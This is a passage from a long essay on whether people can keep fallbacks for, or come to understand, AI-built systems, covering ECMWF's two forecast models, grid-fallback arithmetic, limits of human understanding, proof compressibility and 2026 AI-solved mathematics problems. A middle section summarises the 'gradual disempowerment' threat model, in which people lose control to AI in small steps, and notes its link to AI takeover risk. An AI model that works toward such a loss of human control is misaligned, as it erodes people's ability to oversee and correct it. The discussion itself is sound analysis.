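A forecast from the AIFS takes about a thousandth of the energy of one from the physics-based IFS. Adding the AIFS therefore hardly increased energy use, while dropping the IFS would save nearly all the energy used to run forecasts. In general, the better a new system is, the more wasteful it looks to keep the old one as a fallback.

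The financial costs are harder to separate, because ECMWF's accounts do not divide computing costs between the two models. ECMWF signed a four-year contract worth more than €80 million for its current supercomputer. According to its *Financial Statements of Account 2024*, it spent £23.6 million on computing that year, out of total operating costs of £170 million. It also set aside £8.4 million for a four-year programme to speed up its work on machine learning, or about £2.1 million a year. The £23.6 million covers both models, and a quarter of the supercomputer's capacity goes to member countries for their own work, so ECMWF could save far less than that by giving up the physics-based forecast.

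ECMWF also keeps enough of its supercomputer's capacity in reserve for technical faults and urgent reruns, as Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services*. An organisation that keeps a fallback but not the capacity to run it may be unable to switch when it needs to.

### Why the AI model still needs the physics

Another reason for ECMWF to keep the IFS is that the AIFS cannot run without it. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis. To produce it, ECMWF takes a short forecast from the physics-based model and adjusts it to fit about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations. Both models start from this analysis. In its newsletter, ECMWF notes that the vast majority of learned weather models depend on its physics-based data for training and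 starting conditions.

If the AIFS fails, forecasters still have the IFS, but if the system that produces the analysis fails, they lose both. Anyone who counts the two models as independent sources of forecasts therefore overestimates how well protected forecasters are against a failure.

ECMWF wants to remove this dependence. Its paper *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that forecasts directly from observations. AI-DOP works through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps to establish a starting state, then forecasts from there. ECMWF runs two versions every day, one with grid squares about 100 kilometres across and the other with grid squares about 30 kilometres across. Neither the training nor the daily runs use the physics-based analysis.

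If AI-DOP succeeds, a fault in the analysis will no longer stop every forecast, so the two systems will be better backups for each other. But ECMWF will also have one less reason to pay for the IFS. Physicists and programmers now maintain the IFS because the AIFS depends on it, which gives ECMWF a backup at almost no extra cost. Once the AI can run alone, someone will have to argue for keeping the IFS purely as a backup. ECMWF has not reached that point, and its May update said that standalone machine-learning systems were "not yet operationally proven".

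### Four ways replacement can fail

**A fallback that is large enough when people adopt a new system may be too small a generation later.** Short-stemmed wheat seemed safe because farmers could go back to older varieties, but this became less realistic over time. Between the mid-1960s and 1999, India's wheat yields roughly tripled and its population doubled. Better irrigation and more fertiliser account for part of the rise in yields, but the older, taller wheat tends to fall over when farmers fertilise it heavily. Farmers could still have planted it in 1999, but it would have fed far fewer people than the country then had.

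**Other systems rely on the new system's exact behaviour.** Software engineers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. If a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including those its makers never promised.

ECMWF had a version of this problem in May 2026, when it upgraded the IFS. The upgrade made the analysis more accurate, but the AIFS's forecasts got significantly worse when they started from it. The AIFS had been trained on the old analysis, including its errors. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF fixed the problem. ECMWF had five months of data from early versions of the upgraded system. Using only this data in the final stage of training did not work well, because the model either fitted the small sample too closely or learned too little from it. Mixing the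 new data with older data worked better.

The repair was good but incomplete. When Chantry and colleagues measured each version against its own analysis, the AIFS's errors in near-ground air temperature were still up to 30% larger than before in parts of the Arctic. The AIFS ensemble was still generally better there than the upgraded IFS when they measured against observations instead.

ECMWF recovered most of the lost accuracy without explaining what any of the AIFS's parameters did, which supports the view that people can manage without understanding. But ECMWF could retrain the model only because it had months of data from running the new analysis before switching to it. It would not have had that data after a sudden change.

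People outside ECMWF also had to adapt. After supplying test data for several months, ECMWF warned users in *Confirmation* (2026) that the upgrade could "critically impact your processing chains". Europe's flood-warning services now use AIFS forecasts too. Each new user like this makes switching back more work.

**The switch has to happen everywhere at once.** During the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes. But many of the affected computers could no longer start, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, and almost 3% were still out of service six days later. Everyone knew what the replacement was, but it was hard to get it to millions of machines.

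Replacing a system is even harder if its machines have to work together. Sweden prepared for four years to move from driving on the left to driving on the right, then switched in a single night in 1967 because all drivers had to change at the same time. If an AI designed the signals that cars use to negotiate with each other at junctions, a car that went back to an older set of signals would endanger the others.

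**The function never existed before AI supplied it.** ECMWF says that nothing fundamental prevents AI-DOP from producing a new forecast every half hour. If airports began to plan landings around these forecasts and the system later failed, they would have no older source of half-hourly global forecasts to return to. They could go back to planning without them, as they do now, unless they had since scheduled more flights than the old methods can handle.

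### A fallback that covers 70% of demand

How much a limited fallback helps depends heavily on what happens to the demand it cannot meet. Suppose a weather centre produces 1,000 local forecasts a day with an AI model, and its older model can produce only 700. When the AI model fails, the centre can drop the 300 forecasts for places where the weather is calm. It might instead produce all 1,000 in less detail, or deliver some of them late. Dropping 300 forecasts does not make the other 700 worse, so 70% of the capacity gives at least 70% of the benefit, and more if the centre chooses well.

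Now suppose an AI-designed control system runs a power grid with a demand of 10,000 megawatts, and the older control system can manage power stations supplying only 7,000. A grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. If they don't match, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. At first, it falls at a rate of

f × D ÷ (2 × H × S),

where f is the normal frequency, D is the shortfall, S is the capacity of the generators still running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full output. With f at 50 hertz, D at 3,000 megawatts, S at 7,000 megawatts and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 2.7 hertz a second. Below about 47.5 hertz, power stations start to disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortfall worse. The grid would reach that level in slightly less than a second.

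A fallback that covers 70% of demand may supply nobody, because the grid may collapse unless automatic equipment cuts off the other 30%, about 3,000 megawatts, within a second. A collapsed grid is slow to restart because most power stations need electricity to start up. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds in April 2025, Spain took until the next morning to restore almost all of its supply.

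A planned switch would be far less harmful. Operators could stay in control by first disconnecting customers in turn, so that demand never exceeded 7,000 megawatts. If hospitals and other essential users needed 1,000 megawatts all the time, the remaining customers would want 9,000 and get 6,000. Each of them would have no power for about eight hours a day, which would be miserable.

The same fallback therefore gives people control over a grid if they choose when to use it, but perhaps not if they need it without warning. Whether the switch is planned makes much less difference for a weather service.

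### Gradual disempowerment

To replace a system, people need the authority to order the switch and a reason to order it, as well as the ability to make it. *Gradual disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, argues that people may lose both the authority and the reason in small steps. In its account, this could happen simply because AI becomes cheaper or better than people at almost everything they do for society, including work, decisions, art and companionship, even if no AI seizes power or disobeys its owner.

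Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI did the work instead, the government would have less reason to listen to them. The researchers compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would need the influence they had lost to reverse it.

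Competition could eliminate fallbacks even when everybody would like to keep them, because maintaining two systems costs more than maintaining one. Each company can sensibly drop its own fallback and rely on the others to keep theirs, until none is left. ECMWF is partly sheltered from this pressure because governments pay for much of its work and it has a public duty to deliver forecasts. Its decision to keep both models is therefore weak evidence of what a private company would do.

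In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked for more concrete scenarios of how attempts at coordination would fail. A reply conceded that the paper had not fully worked out how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of an AI takeover. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* praises one of the paper's main points, that cultures have so far had to keep people productive in order to survive and that AI could remove this constraint.

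Another objection is that people could keep their share of the wealth by owning stock in AI companies or taxing them. This might well protect their incomes, but it would do less for their ability to take back control, since someone who lives on dividends from an automated power company is no better able to run a power station.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how alignment researchers often respond by leaving the problem to future AI systems. A trustworthy AI could help people build and maintain fallbacks. But if people need an AI to switch away from AI, they still depend on one, and they are safer only if they have better reasons to trust the new system than the old one.

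### Practising the switch

Organisations can find out whether a fallback works by using it. Netflix has done this for more than a decade with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so engineers discover hidden dependencies when they are available to fix them.

In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, beginners had to repair an application after losing their AI assistant. This didn't test replacement, because the participants had no older application to return to. To test replacement, a power company could hand part of its grid to the older control system for a day when demand is low and record what broke. ECMWF could withhold AIFS forecasts from its flood forecasters for a week and see which warnings came late.

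A successful drill is evidence only that the fallback works with the current staff and load. The company would have to repeat the drill as people left and demand grew, and at some point run it on the busiest days, when a fallback with limited capacity is most likely to fail.

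## Whether some designs are beyond human understanding in principle

If people have no adequate fallback for an AI-designed system, they need to understand it. The argument's fourth premise is that they could not do so in time, or at all. If they could not understand it at all, neither money nor an early start would help. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the human mind has such limits, usually with consciousness as their example. Mathematicians have proved that most long strings of symbols have no short description, and that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. At first sight, these results seem to imply that many designs must be incomprehensible.

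### The case for a limit

No amount of training could teach a rat what an electron is. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys may grasp things that rats cannot, and people grasp things that monkeys cannot. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to understand everything. Something people cannot understand could still be natural, just as electrons are natural even though no monkey will ever have a theory of them.

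McGinn thinks some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces consciousness, but that people cannot understand the explanation. He argues that introspection shows people only their experiences, not how these depend on the brain. Looking at the brain does not help either, because the senses show only things arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain an experience.

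The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people can solve at least in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. In a text on his website, chomsky.info (2020), he argues that the properties of the mind that give it "enormous scope" should also limit it. Countless theories fit any set of observations, so a mind equally open to all of them would never settle on one. People find good theories quickly because their minds favour certain kinds, and this may keep them from ever considering others. One of his examples is a rat that can learn complicated mazes, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered fork.

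One limit on human understanding is working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven items, and later estimates are closer to four. Suppose a component's behaviour depends on twenty others, each of which can be on or off. That gives 2^20 combinations, about a million. If no rule summarises how the component behaves across them, nobody can hold its behaviour in mind.

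However, a single item in working memory can contain a lot of information. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) points out that people remember more of what they observe if they can compress it, for example because a pattern repeats. In an experiment published in 1980, a student who could at first repeat about seven digits reached 79 after some 230 hours of practice. A keen runner, he had learned to store groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for a mile. He could still repeat only about six letters. The limits of working memory therefore rule out understanding a design only if nobody can find good ways to group its parts.

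McGinn and Chomsky make it plausible that the human mind has limits, but not that AI-designed systems lie beyond them. McGinn's later work suggests that such systems lie within those limits. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes his view that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness resists being analyzed this way. Computer programs and pixelated chips both consist of such elements. If McGinn is right, these are the kinds of things people are best equipped to understand, although there may be too many elements for anyone to keep track of.

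### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people have such limits. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's argument is roughly this:

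1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can carry out any calculation that any other computer can.
2. Every mind, including an AI's, works by physical processes that such a computer could simulate.
3. A person with pencil and paper can follow a computer's instructions one at a time, so people can carry out all these calculations too.
4. Other minds can therefore outdo people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with tools.

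Deutsch thinks that claiming something might be beyond human understanding, whatever tools people have, is an appeal to the supernatural. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* replies that Rees's view is more scientific, because natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Believing that an evolved brain has limits is not superstitious, but this reply does not show which step of Deutsch's argument is wrong.

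The second step is widely accepted, and it is hardly in doubt for a computer program. The first and third steps assume unlimited time and paper, which no person has. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for every word it produces. Someone who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to work out a single word.

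Even then, they would know which word the model produces but not why. The argument's main weakness is that people can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Readers made this point in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. One compared the person with the pencil to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Deutsch thinks that people create explanations and do not merely follow instructions. But the fact that computers are universal does not show that people's ability to create explanations is unlimited.

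An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that many adults fail at tasks far simpler than explaining quantum computing. Deutsch answered that if a problem affects 24% of the population, it must lie in people's "software", which they could change by learning, and not in their brains. This does not follow, because short-sightedness is at least as common and is a physical defect of the eye.

Boudry and colleagues make a more modest case against limits. They point out that people no longer think with their brains alone. Writing extends memory, instruments detect ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, and computers model a climate that nobody could simulate in their head. Scientists also divide the work, so a community can understand an experiment that no single member fully understands.

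To show how wrong a prediction about human limits can be, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reasoned that people evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and would therefore never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. Human brains have barely changed since then, but physicists now use both. The example is persuasive about physics, but it is a biased sample, because a history of science mostly covers questions that people managed to answer and would not include a theory that no one could understand.

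Boudry and colleagues accept that progress may slow down. They expect reaching the limits of understanding to feel like sinking into a swamp, where each step takes more effort but none is impossible. They consider a hard limit implausible, though they do not rule out that some theories will never be fully understood. Even without a hard limit, understanding may come too slowly for someone who has to repair a power grid by the end of the week.

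### Dennett's reply to McGinn

In a 1991 review of McGinn's work, the philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that anyone who defends a thesis about the outer limits of human thought "should at least take a peek" at the concepts that new technology has made available (quoted in Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). McGinn had described the problem in terms of mind and matter and said almost nothing about how the brain processes information.

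Dennett also rejected the comparison with animals. Electrons do not baffle a monkey, because it cannot ask what they are, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett later argued that stating a supposedly unanswerable question already gives researchers something to investigate.

In a 1989 paper, McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not form the concept of an atom. So a mind may be able to ask a question without being able to answer it. But people can also misjudge their own limits. McGinn notes that John Locke thought the true science of matter was beyond people for much the same reason, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

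Although Dennett's reply does not prove that people can understand everything, it shows how much McGinn would have to establish. As Boudry and colleagues put it, he would need to rule out every possible combination of tools and collaborators, including tools that nobody has invented yet. An AI-designed system is a poor candidate for a mystery in Chomsky's sense, because people can easily state the question, such as why a certain pixel is metal, and can experiment on the system as much as they like.

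Vlerick and Boudry add that people can have a true theory without being able to grasp it intuitively. Physicists can calculate the properties of a four-dimensional cube, for example, but probably cannot picture one. Chomsky (2014) illustrates the same distinction with the history of science in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, a lecture at the Vatican. Isaac Newton's law of gravity implied that bodies act on each other across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists eventually stopped expecting the world to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

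People have an accurate description of most AI-designed systems from the start, because the design file records every pixel or line of code. Whether they can understand a system depends largely on whether a shorter description of it exists, a question mathematicians can state precisely.

### Most long strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print 0 a million times. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. For a string produced by a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of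 a program that translates one language into the other.

Counting shows how rare compressible strings are. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, somebody needs a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n − k − 1) = 2^(n − k) − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n − k) of the 2^n strings of n bits can be shortened by more than k bits. This is fewer than one in 2^k, which means fewer than one in a million for k = 20 and fewer than one in 10^30 for k = 100.

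Counting arguments show that almost all strings of bits are incompressible, but this does not mean that almost all designs are beyond understanding. Although any design can be stored as a string of bits, almost none of the possible strings are working designs. Most million-bit strings would do nothing useful if run as programs. The strings that meet a demanding specification are a tiny, unusual subset, and counting does not show how compressible they are.

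A particular large design may have no shorter description, but Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that nobody can prove this. Suppose someone could prove from the usual axioms of mathematics that every program that outputs a certain string is longer than a million bits. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and print the string. This program would need only a few thousand bits, yet it would output a string that supposedly needs more than a million. So, if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists.

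### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A large design that a program found by search usually does have a short description, because anyone can repeat the search:

complexity of the design ≤ length of the specification + length of the search program + length of the random seed + a constant.

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go entirely from games against itself. It has tens of millions of parameters, but in principle somebody could regenerate them from the rules of Go, a fairly short training program and the random seed, which is a number that determines all the random choices made during training.

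This does not hold for every system. A language model's description would have to include its training text, which can take up more space than the model. Thompson's tone detector depended on the physics of one particular chip, so repeating the search would require that chip or a very detailed description of it. The Princeton layouts are so small that listing their pixels takes less space than the search program.

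Even when a system has a short description, that description does not explain its behavior. AlphaGo Zero can be described briefly by the rules of Go and its training program, so it counts as simple by this measure. It is still hard to understand, because someone who has read both does not know why it plays one move rather than another.

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure in 1988 that captures the difference. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time that its shortest program takes to run. (More exactly, it is the least time among all programs that are at most a few bits longer than the shortest, so that one slow program does not make a simple string look deep.)

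| String | Shortest program | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Short |
| A million coin tosses | About as long as the string | Short, because the program just prints the string |
| AlphaGo Zero's parameters, if no shortcut exists | Short | Very long |

Bennett thought of an object's depth as the amount of work that went into making it, which its owner doesn't have to repeat. A table of the planets' future positions is valuable because it saves people from doing calculations they could do themselves using the laws of motion. The largest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over forty days, and its parameters hold the result of that work.

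A deep design has no short program that produces it quickly, so no short set of notes will let people reconstruct it quickly, since the notes would amount to such a program. This is the best mathematical support for the idea that some designs resist explanation. But people who want to understand a design already have it, and seeing why it works can take much less effort than finding it.

A long search also does not prove that its result is deep. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes, and the claim needs no other explanation. Better methods now find the factors in less than a second. Similarly, an AI's design that took a long search to find could turn out not to be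 deep if somebody found a quick rule that leads to it. Usually nobody can rule this out, because no general method can calculate a string's depth.

### How new concepts shorten proofs

Whether a justification is short also depends on which concepts people have. A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover it. Someone who tries one arrangement after another will fail for a very long time without learning why. The proof is short for someone who considers the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

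The solver has to introduce the colours, because the puzzle does not mention them. In 2004 Michael Alekhnovich proved that in resolution, a simple system of logic that many computer programs use, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the width of the board. A person who thinks of colouring can give the same proof, a few sentences long, for a board of any size.

Kurt Gödel discovered a far more extreme version of this in 1936, which mathematicians call the speed-up theorem. Some statements have only enormously long proofs in one system of axioms but short proofs in a stronger system. Let S be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements, and consider this sentence:

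"This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10^100 symbols."

If the sentence were false, S would contain a proof of it, and so would prove something false. So the sentence is true. S can also prove it, by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of it. But because the sentence is true, any proof in S has at least 10^100 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Adding the axiom that S never contradicts itself gives a stronger system, in which the reasoning in this paragraph can become a proof of manageable length. Gödel's theorem shows that there is no limit to how much a statement's shortest proofs in the two systems can differ in length.

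People who find that a result has no short proof should ask which axioms and concepts they are using. A new idea may bring the result within reach, as with the chessboard. This is a reason not to infer from the length of an AI's proof that people could never understand the result.

The theorem does not guarantee that the right idea always exists, though. Suppose people could calculate, from the length of any provable statement in some system, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for a system that includes arithmetic. So whatever limit people calculate this way, every such system contains short statements whose shortest proofs exceed it. A stronger system shortens some of these proofs but has other short statements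 with the same problem.

Some true statements will never be provable by people in practice, but the reasons a circuit works need not be among them. If an AI has verified its design, a computer has already written a finite proof, and the question is how far people can shorten it.

### Comprehensibility as length

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 27 November 2026) proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything already in the library adds nothing to the proof's size, so a number theorist can follow in one page what would take a beginner several books. Stan Letovsky was responding to complaints that a recent batch of OpenAI's proofs gave no insight. He also used a library in his 1980s doctoral thesis on how computers might understand programs. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program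 and replaced each with a name from the library.

On this account, a proof can become shorter in two ways. The writer can use concepts that readers already know, or can name a part that the proof repeats. If the same ten lines occur in fifty places, one definition turns 500 lines into ten lines and fifty short references. *The slogan strikes again*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. Early number theorists had to prove many facts separately for each kind of number. Later mathematicians could prove them once for all groups, and then only check that something was a group.

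Letovsky cites a March 2026 paper by Vitaly Aksenov and colleagues, who tested whether human mathematics has this structure. One of them, the mathematician Michael Freedman, illustrates the idea with powers of ten in *Compression Is All You Need* (2026). Somebody who can only write 1 + 1 + 1 needs 7,352 ones to write the number 7,352. With names for ten, a hundred and a thousand, they need only 17 pieces (seven thousands, three hundreds, five tens and two ones). With names for the powers of ten up to a million, they can write any number below ten million with at most 63 pieces.

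This works because order does not matter in addition. For strings of letters, where order matters, the researchers showed that even a fairly large stock of named chunks only increases the length of the strings people can write with a given number of pieces by a fixed factor. They then examined Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Definitions at every level were about equally long, but when the researchers replaced every name with what it stood for, the length grew exponentially with the number of levels. The mathematics people practise therefore behaves more like numbers than like strings of letters. The researchers conclude that it occupies a tiny, highly compressible part of all possible mathematics.

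That conclusion is weak evidence about what AI will produce, because people wrote Mathlib and presumably left out whatever they could not compress enough to follow. An AI that searches without this restriction might find useful results in the mathematics that does not compress.

Researchers have applied a similar measure to AI models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers proofs that a small model reaches a certain accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about how the model works can prove this by running it on every possible input, but the proof will be extremely long. To shorten it, they need to use facts about the model's internal workings, so the length of the proof indicates how much of the model they have understood.

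### Why short is not the same as clear

Letovsky argues that size clearly affects comprehensibility, though he says many people's first reaction is that it can't be that simple. He adds that elegance and simplicity often make a proof shorter anyway. There is good evidence that size matters. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, described in *ProofOptimizer*, to simplify machine-written proofs because their excessive length makes them hard for people to understand. The mathematician Heather Macbeth (2025) cleaned up several AI-written proofs by hand and found that much of one solution was irrelevant. She points out that the AI systems were trained only to find proofs, with no reward for good ones.

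Removing irrelevant steps makes a proof clearer, but shortening it further can make it less clear. In Lean, a whole proof can consist of the word "decide", which tells the computer to check by calculation whether a statement is true. Such a proof is very short but doesn't explain why the statement is true. Luke Sernau's rewritten version of Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in two editions, and the one for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Short code can also be hard to understand. The fast inverse square root takes only a few lines of code but needs several pages of explanation.

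A theorem by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram is a harder case for Letovsky. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "true" and "false", and mathematicians had long wondered how simple its axioms could be. In 2000 Wolfram found the simplest possible answer, a single short axiom, and used a computer to prove that it is enough:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

Here a · b means "not both a and b". The proof has 307 steps, and Wolfram once printed it on two pages in tiny type. Mathematicians understand many far longer proofs, but Wolfram reports in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody has made much headway in understanding this one in a quarter of a century.

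The intermediate results seem to be part of what makes the proof hard to understand. The longest contains 60 symbols, and apart from the familiar rule a · b = b · a, the ones the proof uses most do not seem to have appeared in mathematics before. People could name and memorize them, which would shorten the written proof, but Wolfram thinks this would be pointless unless they connected to ideas that are useful elsewhere. He leaves open whether an understandable proof exists. It is also unclear how many people have seriously looked for one, since little depends on the answer.

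A better measure would count both the length of the text and the work left to the reader. "Decide" would then score badly, because a reader would have to do the whole calculation to see why the statement is true. A useful library would also contain only concepts that help with many problems, as groups do. Both changes keep Letovsky's main idea that comprehensibility depends on what readers already know.

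It also means that a design could be short for an AI and long for people, if the AI had a better library. *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (Venkatesh, 2025) speculates that automation may drastically change the concepts mathematicians use. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that some AI discoveries will rest on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can explain to each other but not to people. It offers this as a provocation and gives no example.

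If the new concepts have definitions, people can study them one at a time, as mathematics students do with concepts such as groups. Students need about eight years at university to reach the frontier of an established field such as number theory, even with textbooks and with teachers who already understand the field.

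## Building understanding after the fact, and what it costs

Experts who already have that training can sometimes explain an AI's result within a day. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems, and specialists then worked out why the answers were right. Their efforts are the best evidence so far on the weaker claim in the argument's fourth premise, that people could not build the necessary understanding in time.

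| Result | Announced in 2026 | First good explanation | Who wrote it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 20 July | 21 July | One mathematician, drawing on others' work | A geometric reason for one step |
| Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | 20 May | The same day, after a private preview | Nine mathematicians | Why the AI took some harder routes |
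| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | 7 November, after a private preview | Four computer scientists | The AI's stronger numerical bounds |
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | 23 August | Still under way in September | Several geometers | How the original argument relates to the formal proof |

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and combines them, by addition and multiplication, into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when such a map is reversible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the output. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether the map is reversible near a given point. If the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture was that it is then reversible as a whole.

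Levent Alpöge announced a three-variable counterexample he had found with Anthropic's model Fable. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the map's third formula is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second input.

The check does not show why such a map exists, and counting suggests that it shouldn't. The longest formula has degree seven, meaning that the powers in a single term add up to at most seven. Three polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, but the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and here all of them cancel.

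The mathematician Terence Tao removed most of the mystery a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by rewriting an existing geometric explanation with as little specialised geometry as he could. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it arises in three ways, just as 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6. The cubic alone therefore doesn't determine which pair produced it. But if someone knows the original pair and the cubic changes slightly, its roots also move only slightly, so they can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, as long as it was different from the other two. The map can therefore be reversed near such a pair but not in general, as a counterexample requires.

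The pairs of polynomials form a five-dimensional space, which Tao cuts down to three dimensions by imposing two conditions. He then has to show that three ordinary coordinates describe the remaining space, which works for one particular kind of cut. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less than Tao's account does. It gives three simple conditions that determine which terms appear in an equivalent version of the map, but not their coefficients. In Tao's account, the coefficients come from multiplying out the polynomials. His explanation also suggests looking for other counterexamples by trying the same construction with polynomials of other degrees.

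### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is shrunk so that a distance that occurs often becomes one unit. Two grid points are √5 apart if they differ by one step in one direction and two in the other, so every point far from the edge has 8 partners at that distance. It has 16 partners at a distance of √65 and 32 at √1,105, because there are more ways to write 65 and 1,105 as a sum of two squares.

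Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The model replaced whole numbers with larger and larger number systems in which certain primes split into more factors, so each point has far more partners.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves. The model had used many primes and had to balance their number against another quantity. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, noticed that a single prime, such as 101, is enough. The model had also built its number systems by repeated extensions of degree three, although degree two is slightly simpler. The mathematicians don't know why it chose degree three. They found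 only a hint in its chain of thought, the text it produced while working on the problem, where one line mentions possible "nuisances" with degree two. They were able to improve the proof without knowing the reason.

Their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. In the same month, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014 by sharpening every step. Doubling the number of partners per point takes roughly 10^21 times as many points with Sawin's value, whereas with the earlier value that factor would have more than 10^36 digits.

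Other people could soon use the method too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, and that four mathematicians used them to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. By June, contributors were competing to improve the exponent, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). Some of the later progress again came from AI, and *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credits its decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro. But Sawin's improvement is good evidence of human understanding, because he could say which steps were wasteful and how to tighten them.

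### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Some formulas take a string of zeros and ones and output a number between 0 and 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if such a formula is fairly simple and its output varies appreciably, then changing some single bit has a noticeable effect on the output. Such a formula can describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could estimate that likelihood for most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until no bit matters much.

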